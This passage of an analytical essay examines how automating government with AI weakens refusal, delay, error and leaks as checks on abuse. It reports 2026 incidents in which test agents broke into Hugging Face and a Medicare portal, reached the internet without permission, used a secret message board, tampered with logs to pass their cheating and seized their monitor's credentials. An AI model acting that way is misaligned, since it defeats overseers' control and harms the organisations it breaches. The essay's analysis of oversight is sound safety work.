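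Some officials no longer want to keep a person in the process. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the agency lacked the staff and contractors. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only in an agency that had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and monitored its systems continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

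Rojas's conditions would limit the damage an agent can do. The Treasury failed to limit this when it gave a DOGE engineer more access than intended. But Rojas also wants agents to do the work "and then report back to us". Officials who read a report afterwards can only try to reverse a debt notice that an approving officer could have stopped before it was sent. If the agent writes the report, the agency also needs a separate record to check whether it is true.

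Faster procedures also leave less time for objections. According to PYMNTS, Virginia used AI agents to scan regulatory documents, cut permit processing time by nearly 80 per cent and found more than 1.4 billion dollars in annual savings. These figures do not show that software decides who gets a permit, because scanning regulations can reveal unnecessary requirements, and removing them would speed up permits even if people still decided every application. Most applicants clearly benefit, but if a permit that took 50 days now takes ten, a neighbour or clerk who would have noticed a fraudulent application in the third week will notice it after the permit has been issued.

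The Dutch government announced a much larger change on 26 October 2026. It plans to use AI to help cut about 25,000 civil service posts, roughly 15 per cent of the total, and to save 3.5 billion euros a year from 2035. Police and defence are exempt, but some ministries, inspectorates and agencies that carry out policy could lose up to 60 per cent of their staff.

If the plan succeeds, the state would keep most of the people who would have to refuse an order to use force, like the soldiers outside the National Assembly in Seoul. It would lose many of those who handle benefits, registers and payments, where an unlawful operation can look like routine work. Cuts at inspectorates would also leave fewer people to respond to warnings, and in the Robodebt case that response failed even with a fully staffed Ombudsman's office.

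Complaints from the public may also become harder to use. The Straits Times describes an August 2026 study by Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and colleagues, who found 84 cases in 11 countries in which people used AI to send governments a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests. A few hundred complaints were enough to start an investigation of Robodebt, but in an office that receives thousands of polished letters a week, the same number could easily go unnoticed or wait months for an answer. Charging a fee for each complaint would reduce the number, but Schmitz and his colleagues warn that it could exclude people with genuine claims, and many of the people pursued under Robodebt were poor.

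The extra work is one reason to doubt that the Dutch posts will disappear as planned. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, pointed out that the government had hired more people after earlier cuts, and that AI-written complaints could make more staff necessary again.

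## How quickly people noticed AI agents that broke their limits in 2026

The Robodebt program applied a bad rule exactly as its designers had written it. In 2026, by contrast, AI agents did things their developers had not intended, and broke into other organisations' computer systems. None of them was trying to take over a state, but the dates of the incidents show how long companies and governments took to notice software acting outside its limits, and then to tell anyone.

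The two best documented cases involve agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In one, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, an agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also reported break-ins.

| Break-in | Act | Victim noticed | Developer noticed | Government or public told |
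|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July |
| Medicare portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and the prime minister told the public on 24 September |
| New South Wales government, by an OpenAI agent | Around the end of September | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours |
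| Three organisations, by Anthropic models | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent entered the portal, so many accounts give that date.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had moved through several of the company's internal networks over a weekend. The company's later forensic timeline, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, runs from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, when its security team cut off network access. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first confirmed exposure of internal data to early on 11 July, so the agents had about 58 hours inside the networks before the cutoff.

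That is fast compared with the secrets that took years to come out, but it was too slow to stop the agents from downloading private source code, which they did about 13 hours before their last recorded action.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Afterwards it changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. Its analysts also lost time when they sent the attack records to commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts switched to an open-weight model, which they could run on their own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The safeguards slowed only the defenders, because OpenAI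 had turned off some of its agents' safeguards for the test.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. On 16 July it wrote that it did not know which model had powered them. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered by accident that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, which had not contributed to the break-in. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.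 OpenAI thus traced the break-in nine days after it began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

Once it knew, OpenAI disclosed the basic facts quickly, publishing its first account on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company first described the agents' secret message board at a conference on 5 August. The full report three weeks later revealed how much OpenAI's staff had seen before the break-in.

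### Alerts that did not stop the test

OpenAI staff had several earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on an unapproved message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, a day after agents gained administrator rights over an internal service. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

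Late on 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. This error exposed them without anyone having to understand what they were doing. Staff investigated, found the intrusion and took the service offline. They repaired the weakness they had found, reported it to the supplier and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face on 11 July.

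Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because people who could have ended the test knew about the activity two weeks before the break-in. Detection took about a day, but the response failed. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders in charge of incidents did not know how significant the message board was, although the May team had seen it and the June responders had identified it.

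OpenAI says its current monitoring, which checks the reasoning models write down as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this assessment after it knew what to look for. The alert would also have come much later than the one in June, so it would have helped only if whoever received it had made a different decision.

### Ninety-seven days at the Medicare portal

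An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the Medicare statistics portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the following months from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. With these records, readers can distinguish slow detection of the breach from slow disclosure.

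| Period | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not noticed the break-in |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | The government read, checked and discussed the warning before announcing it |

The government's own count of 84 days before OpenAI's email mixes the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.

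Services Australia, which runs the portal, never detected the agent. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to search its records of past tests and training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Australia might therefore never have heard about the Medicare breach if Hugging Face's security team had missed the intruders in its own systems.

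This late discovery was possible because OpenAI could search records of billions of old runs for signs of trouble. A clerk who has done something improper may leave no trace. But such a search happens only if someone decides to look, and the developer, rather than the victim, held the records.

The next 29 days had a different cause. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected. Asked why it had not contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and corrected it later, though warning before checking risks a false alarm. Kwon said the company would now take this approach.

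The email arrived at 2:42 in the morning in an inbox where the public reports security weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said it was prone to hoaxes. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. The security team began checking the claim on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the portal offline at six that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard that Saturday, nine days after the email arrived.

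None of the officials seems to have tried to obstruct anything. A daily inbox check, a weekend and a technical review took up more than five and a half days before the portal went offline. A weekly batch and an absent deputy held up the order in the invented ministry in much the same way, but this time the friction delayed the response. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept access to the portal, so the delay probably didn't make that break-in worse, but it left the weakness open for 88 days to anyone else who found it.

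The government then kept the matter quiet as well. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Two days earlier OpenAI had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six incident reports, and Tom's Hardware observed that the Medicare case did not appear to be among them. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a slower track for security reasons. Delay is sensible while attackers could still use the weakness, but the portal had been offline since 15 September, nine days before the public heard. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health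 portal* (2026).

OpenAI gave notice of a later break-in much faster. Kwon told the hearing that the company had alerted the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. He credited real-time monitoring of models in training, which sets off an alarm when they use the internet improperly. This is only one case, described by the company while it was under heavy political pressure. But if the figure is right, better monitoring and a rule to notify victims at once could have prevented most of OpenAI's delay over Medicare.

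### Faulty tests and an agent that declined

Some of the agents got out of their test environments partly because people had misconfigured the tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations during such tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches publicly on 30 July, at least three months after the first.

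One of OpenAI's mistakes was to set tasks that could not be completed. On 8 May it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files although the test blocked internet access. The agent tried to get online anyway. OpenAI later said that impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages they sent one another had combined to cause the Hugging Face incident.

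Mistakes in the tests gave the agents an opportunity, but error also briefly exposed them when they caused the crash on 4 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. A passage quoted in the online discussion of the paper shows that one of them judged another agent's activity to be malicious and refused to take part. The attack went ahead without it, as the shootings at Józefów did without the men who stepped out. The refusal also didn't give OpenAI a timely warning, because the company learned that its own agents were involved only after the unrelated alert on 19 July.

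### Incidents that nobody has found

These detection times come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, so the table leaves out the longer times for break-ins that remain undiscovered. The Medicare case nearly went undiscovered too. Grimes's estimates of how fast secrets leak have the same weakness.

Nobody has a reliable total of these incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that the Hugging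 Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". Inc. Russia reports that most of the 80 had not been public before, and that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. The three counts measure different things and probably overlap.

Searching for older cases is expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and its review of tests goes back only to November 2025. Few ministries could afford to examine their own systems on that scale.

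Outside investigators have also seen only part of the record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. They state that the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. An investigation into why people responded so slowly would have to cover events from at least as early as May.

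The agents were mostly trying to complete tests, and an AI trying to take over a state would have much more reason to stay hidden. Greenblatt reports that some agents tried to tamper with logs, though only to make the scoring system accept their cheating. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI obtained their monitoring tool's credentials less than three hours after the tool had raised its alert. If they had obtained the credentials before the alert and silenced the tool, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

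## What partial automation removes, and proposals to put it back

Legal scholars who study AI in government mostly fear software that does whatever a president wants, whereas OpenAI's agents alarmed people by doing things their developers had not intended. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by several American legal scholars, warns of less resistance to orders, less exposure of scandals and action too quick for courts to stop, which correspond to losses of refusal, leaks and delay. The agenda is concerned with a human president, but a misaligned AI that gave orders in the president's name would benefit from the same changes.

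### Obedience, secrecy and speed

Software lacks the reasons officials have for refusing orders. Officials may face prosecution under a later president, the law protects them if they refuse to break it, and they have their own moral and political commitments. The scholars expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will build government AI to obey.

How much refusal this would remove depends on the office. Most participants in the laboratory experiments obeyed, as did most of the staff who averaged incomes by hand for Robodebt, so automating that kind of work removes little actual resistance. But officers in Seoul did not carry out an order to drag lawmakers out, and obedient machines in their place probably would have.

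A draft contract clause from GSA, the US federal government's purchasing agency, gives some support to the prediction about software. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce an answer or analysis because of its supplier's discretionary policies. The clause does not require suppliers to retrain their models, so a model that had learned to refuse certain requests could presumably still refuse them. GSA postponed the clause and took comments until 3 April 2026, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

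The prediction about secrecy is less certain. Lawfare predicts that government AI will not blow the whistle, because developers must build it to keep secrets, and that officials may therefore give it their most controversial work. But language models do not always follow instructions. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes WhistleBench, which tests how likely a model is to pass information to an official, a journalist or an internal authority when no user has asked it to. A government that found its software doing this would probably have the supplier remove the behaviour.

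The scandals that Lawfare cites, such as My Lai and the Snowden disclosures, led to reforms but came out too late to have stopped a quick operation, so automation removes less protection against that kind of operation.

Speed matters most when a court cannot undo the result. Citizens would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get against the federal government. In the payment-transfer example, the chance of a timely response was lost while two people were still signing. But time alone doesn't help, since the courts had years in the Robodebt case.

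Lawfare also points out that an AI system can act online without revealing that it belongs to a government. Hugging Face could shut out its intruders without knowing who controlled them, but a judge cannot order anyone to stop until somebody has identified who is responsible.

### An oracle trained on the president

Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argued in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the real limit on American presidents has been practical. No one person can supervise nearly three million employees, and career officials can slow-walk a directive, misread it or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein quoted Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

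AI could change that, he said, if its developers trained it on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Officials would have to clear their memos and decisions with the model, which would in effect give the president an opinion on matters he had never thought about, such as wetland permits. White House staff would show him a sample of recent decisions and correct the model where it had misjudged him.

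Such a sample would be weak protection against a model with aims of its own. If the model skewed one decision in a thousand and staff checked 50 at random, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one skewed decision, and they would still have to recognise it. Officials who had to ask the oracle instead of telephoning the president would also be relying on the software to verify its own orders.

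In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build this within three to five years, or that anyone could train a model on preferences as unstable as Donald Trump's. Rozenshtein conceded that a complete version might take a long time. He expected simple decisions, such as scoring asylum applications, to be automated first, and thought that even a president with 10 per cent more power would matter a great deal.

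Goldsmith also asked whether the argument assumed away the problem of aligning AI. Rozenshtein answered that the systems need only be better aligned with the president than his officials are. That may be enough for a president who wants to get things done, but that comparison leaves out how the failures are distributed. Suppose that each of 1,000 officials has a 10 per cent chance of departing from the president's wishes, and that a single model that could replace them all has a 1 per cent chance. The model is the better agent on average, but about 100 officials will depart in many different directions, whereas if the model departs, it will do so in all 1,000 offices at once. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) makes the related point that one wicked official can do only limited harm, while a single AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies.

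In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks the greater risk lies in the information that flows up to the president. He expects presidents to consult one model in the Oval Office that draws on data from across the government and recommends decisions. He cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44 per cent of senior executives said AI advice would lead them to override a decision they had already planned. The survey did not cover presidents, and SAP sells AI products, but the figure makes it easier to imagine a president doing the same.

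A misaligned AI could use the oracle to forge the president's orders, or the adviser to persuade him to give them himself.

DiNapoli would split the adviser into agents by department or task, so that facts invented by one do not reach the rest and auditors can see which agent did what. The separation would need to be enforced. OpenAI's agents, for example, left one another messages on a board that nobody had approved. Agents built on the same model may also share the same flaw.

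### Colleagues who argue back

Michael Livermore, another law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that too much efficiency may be incompatible with liberal democracy. Officials in a liberal democracy argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and deliberately delay decisions they oppose. He wants to preserve institutions where this is common, and says that isolated workers clicking "approve" would keep only formal control.

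The evidence supports him on isolation. Milgram's participants usually refused once they had seen others refuse. At Józefów, the major excused men one at a time, and the shooting continued. But an institution full of people can also fail, as the two departments behind Robodebt did.

Livermore overstates when he writes that an algorithm "will always salute sharply". OpenAI's agents broke the limits set for them, and one refused to join an attack, but its refusal did not stop it.

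He accepts that some automation may be worth the loss. Albania has announced that an AI system will choose all its public suppliers, for contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year, because officials there have been corrupt. But he warns that contracts can also help new communities gain a place in politics, and a program may not distinguish this from favouritism. A more direct worry is that a misaligned system in this role would direct a billion dollars a year without needing an accomplice.

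States also depend on people who don't work for them. Rulers have needed taxpayers, workers and recruits, which has given them a reason to keep those people cooperative. If AI did most of that work, governments would need human cooperation less, and people could lose influence gradually without anyone seizing power. Nothing that governments had automated by late 2026 comes close to this. Soldiers, police and taxpayers are still human, and the Dutch plan to cut the civil service exempts soldiers and police. This loss of influence is therefore more a possible result of further automation than an effect of partial automation so far.

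### Whose orders friction obstructs

Friction also obstructs elected leaders. Goldsmith pointed out that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, which presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to control. He could not see why it would be dictatorship if the president was elected and the AI obeyed the law.

Rozenshtein replied that people should imagine the same power in the hands of the party they oppose. He added that nobody yet knows how to make an AI follow the law reliably, and that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may express what voters want better than one person can.

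Goldsmith's objection is much stronger against covert obstruction than against open refusal. An official who openly refuses an unlawful order is defending a statute that elected legislators passed, and the leader can answer her in public or in court. Quietly losing a file, however, can defeat a lawful policy without voters ever finding out. Slow-walking may hinder a takeover, but it works just as well against a pension reform, and the official alone decides which to obstruct. Anyone designing a replacement for friction therefore has good reason to protect open refusal and disclosure and to leave out slow-walking.

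Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, grant that AI could let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly. They describe civil servants as ballast because their number and long service make sudden change harder. If AI replaced them, changing one instruction could make a welfare programme favour one group over another. An elected minister, an intruder or an AI system could make that change if they had the access to edit the instruction.

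Slow government also harms citizens, and much of the delay protects nobody. Gao's *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier* gives the example of language barriers, which keep people from using public services. The European Union has 24 official languages and supports machine translation, and Canada has built its own translation system for the civil service. Machine translation removes a delay without removing an official who could object, so governments can accept some kinds of automation and reject others.

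Lawfare concedes that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily and will probably continue to lag behind companies. This delay leaves time to design safeguards but doesn't replace them, because a ministry can automate its payments long before the rest of the government catches up.

### Logs and the people who learn from them

Software can also keep better records than people do. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) expects automated record-keeping to make government more transparent, but warns that leaders could use the same records to enforce conformity. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to help legislators and the public understand material too complex to read unaided, so that Congress can focus its limited attention on the agency decisions that matter.

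The Medicare break-in supports this hope, because it was discovered through OpenAI's logs, not by anyone in Australia. Gossip still has the advantage that nobody has to decide to look for it. A log can hold complete proof of a crime for years if the only people allowed to read it never open it.

Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that the fixed criteria and repeatable checks an agency needs to make AI decisions defensible also show insiders what the system will approve. The checks make open violations easier to spot, but a later government could keep revising an abusive order until the software approved it. In an older bureaucracy, it would have had to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or leak.

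Peterson's formal model combines the two effects. Let F₀ be the probability that open abuse succeeds, x the scale of automation and s the degree to which the agency has standardized its checks. The total probability of failure is

F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)(1 − exp(−μ)), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

μ₀ is the opportunity for abuse within the rules when there is no standardization, and η measures how much standardization helps people who look for such opportunities. In an example with invented values, μ₀ is 0.05 and ηx is 0.5. With no standardization (s = 0), F₀ is 0.40 and the total is 0.43. Moderate standardization (s = 0.5) cuts F₀ to 0.10 and the total to 0.33. Full standardization (s = 1) cuts F₀ further, to 0.05, but raises the total to 0.45.

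The reversal depends on grey areas remaining in the law. Peterson notes that more standardization could remain safe if clearer rules removed these grey areas fast enough. The model contains no data, so it cannot show where any real agency stands. A misaligned AI might be better at this kind of search than a president's staff because it could draft thousands of versions overnight.

### Four protections at four stages

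Each way a government can automate affects the protections differently. In the table, cells marked "inferred" rest on reasoning, and the others draw on a case or experiment, often only one.

| Stage | Refusal | Delay | Error | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts and people sign | Remains if signers can see what is wrong. Ministers approved Robodebt from a proposal that left out averaging. | Inferred: mostly remains, because signing still takes human time. | Inferred: signers still make mistakes, but drafts share the faults of one system. | Inferred: signers can talk, but fewer people have worked on the text. |
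| AI decides and people handle exceptions | Remains for designers and in exceptional cases. Robodebt letters needed no officer's consent. | Little remains in routine cases. Robodebt planned 39 times as many reviews as before. | One fault affects many people. That helped the public notice Robodebt within months. | People who receive a letter can complain. Inferred: a concealed decision would produce few complaints. |
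| AI executes and people command | Commanders can decline to give an order. Inferred: below them, only the software could refuse. | Inferred: only steps that software cannot skip remain, such as transport or a notice period that others enforce. | Faults can still expose an operation. A crash revealed OpenAI's agents on 4 July. | Inferred: commanders, engineers and victims remain, as do logs that outsiders can read. |
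| Messages between officials pass through AI | Inferred: officials can refuse, but may never hear that others have. Milgram's participants refused more after seeing others refuse. | Inferred: remains only where the AI allows it, since it could speed up one file and hold back another. | Inferred: people still make mistakes, but the AI could correct or hide them before anyone asks. | Inferred: conversation in person remains, but the AI could alter or hold back written warnings. |

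Any of the first three can coexist with AI that carries messages. An office may then keep all its staff and still lose much of its protection, because colleagues who rely on the software to reach each other cannot easily compare what they know. Niu adds that people tend to approve a polished draft when checking the original records would take more work, so officials might not look for what is missing.

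Rozenshtein also retells the story of Zhao Gao, a Qin chancellor who was planning a revolt and presented a deer to the emperor, calling it a horse. Some officials agreed and some stayed silent. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted. He needed a public test to find out which officials would contradict him. An AI that reads every draft and message could identify them without one, and Rozenshtein notes that American federal employees can expect little privacy in their work email.

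This loss is also the easiest to repair. Officials can telephone one another, meet in person or keep colleagues' numbers on paper, but these measures only help where those colleagues still have their jobs.

### Waiting periods, caps and signatures

A fixed waiting period restores delay directly. In the payment-transfer example, a public notice preserved the time window after software had taken over the other steps, but it helped far less when few witnesses remained. The notice therefore has to reach people who will understand it.

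A ruler can suspend a waiting period by declaring an emergency, or simply ignore it, as Yoon ignored the requirement that his cabinet deliberate. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 continuing national emergencies in the United States and mentions, as one possible reform, ending emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed. A wait is harder to skip if the next step physically depends on it. For example, a central bank that kept its own calendar could refuse to recognise new payment credentials until a date set by a court. Such waits suit acts that are hard to reverse, but in ordinary benefit claims they would hurt the people who need the money soonest.

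Peterson suggests limiting how many versions of a proposal a government can submit for review in a given period, which would slow the search for wording that will pass, and keeping the reviewers institutionally separate from the office that carries out decisions. A similar cap on the number of decisions would restore the limit that staff shortages once imposed unintentionally. Robodebt was planned to carry out about 15,000 reviews a week, and a cap of 1,000 would have spared most of the people affected until somebody noticed the problem. But the cap might also have delayed that discovery, because the large number of letters alerted the newspapers.

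Requiring several human signatures restores the possibility of refusal and adds witnesses. Six independent signatories are much more likely than one to include somebody who refuses. But if all six read the same AI summary, they may miss the same fact, which would remove much of that advantage. A heavy workload also makes signatures less useful, since an official who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. Signatures are a meaningful check only if the signatories have the original documents, time to read them and a way to talk to each other.

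The person who appoints the signatories can usually replace them until one complies, as Nixon did in 1973. Signatories from separate institutions, such as a court and a central bank, would be harder to replace together. A rule that automatically reports every refusal to the legislature would also alert it when a signatory is replaced for refusing.

### Reports from people and from software

Protected reporting channels restore leaks as a source of warning without requiring anyone to refuse first. In the Amsterdam experiment, most of the students who reported the experimenter had appeared obedient to him. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that governments need whistleblower protection more as they rely on private suppliers, whose automated systems already help decide matters such as Medicaid and voter registration. It says that whether people report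 depends partly on how serious the wrongdoing is, whether they might be rewarded and how confident they are that the organisation will act.

It also values internal reports because they can correct mistakes without a public scandal. That is reasonable for honest errors, but internal reports have a poor record against wrongdoing by superiors, as with Colleen Taylor's letter about Robodebt and the first report from My Lai. A channel that leads to a court or legislature is safer, particularly if it doesn't run on the ministry's own network. An executive can still weaken it by dismissing the people who read the reports, and Lawfare lists mass firings of inspectors general among recent trends.

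A reporting channel cannot replace a witness whose job has been automated. The people who still see the system at work are often the supplier's engineers, so protection for witnesses has to cover them. The GSA draft would let a supplier's staff review government data only where that is strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This protects citizens' privacy, but it could rule out the kind of open-ended search that uncovered the Medicare break-in. The draft also requires an audit trail of the system's intermediate steps and notice of a suspected security incident within 72 hours. Both go to the government, which helps if the AI is working against the government, but much less if the people in charge are cooperating with the AI.

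Lawfare asks whether developers could build government AI to alert Congress in appropriate cases, send committees updates in real time or comply with subpoenas automatically. Disclosure would then be built into the system and wouldn't depend on anyone's courage. *Whistleblowing and the machine* treats whistleblowing as breaking a rule, so a system that reports on instruction would not be a whistleblower in that sense. Because it follows an instruction, its reporting is more predictable and easier to test than whistleblowing, but also easier to remove, since whoever writes the instructions can delete the duty to report.

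False alarms would be a serious difficulty. Suppose the software handles a million orders a year, ten of them unlawful. If it flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags one lawful order in a thousand, Congress would receive about 1,000 false alerts and nine true ones each year. Its staff might then want another AI to sort the alerts, which would give that AI control over which ones legislators see.

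A misaligned AI also has good reason not to report itself, so the monitor would have to be a separate system, preferably from another developer, with logs that the monitored AI cannot change and a switch that the executive does not control. Even then, a president could classify the alerts and keep them from Congress, which, as Rozenshtein points out, depends on the executive for secret information.

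### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe proposes that Congress bar the executive from using AI in the functions most open to abuse until Congress has approved the specific system. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Congress would permit testing and less dangerous kinds of software in advance. For anything else, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and its authorized users. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would then vote on an ordinary bill. Officials who wilfully broke the ban and suppliers who helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

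O'Keefe compares this with the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. If one system can do most of a department's work, its design matters at least as much as who heads the department. He also thinks that legislators can judge a particular system more easily than they can write rules for every situation, since a clever AI can obey the law and still exploit gaps in it.

The proposal restores refusal and delay only before deployment, and forces the executive to disclose what it plans to use. Once the system is running, orders can move as fast as the software allows and meet no more resistance than they would without the proposal, unless Congress has made signatures or waiting periods a condition of approval. Tests before approval may also miss a misaligned AI that behaves well while people are watching.

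Its coverage is a larger weakness for the cases that matter here. O'Keefe says that the work of many agencies could be entirely exempt. His list, which he doesn't claim is complete, includes no payment systems, population registers or benefits programmes. Governments have automated the most in these areas, and an unlawful operation can look most like routine work there.

O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that Congress is too divided and has too little expertise to make these decisions. He would give it a new office of AI specialists, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, but admits that this alone would be unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber". Once the ban existed, no system could lawfully run without approval, so deadlock would prevent deployment. That would guard against hasty deployments but also block useful ones, and a president tired of waiting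 could call an operational system a test. O'Keefe regards that loophole as a manageable drafting problem.

Passing the ban is harder than keeping it. A president can veto limits on his own power, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine a majority large enough to override him. A president could also interpret the statute narrowly, and his own Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The penalties might still deter officials and suppliers who expect another party to win the next election, but they would not deter the AI.

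O'Keefe suggests that Congress let approvals for risky systems expire unless it renews them, so that a system would be switched off if Congress did nothing. This would be a real check for the first few years. After that, the department may have lost the people who used to do the work, and Peterson's model suggests that later governments may reverse automation only in part because undoing it costs too much. Congress would then have to choose between renewing approval for a system it distrusted and stopping the payments the system made.
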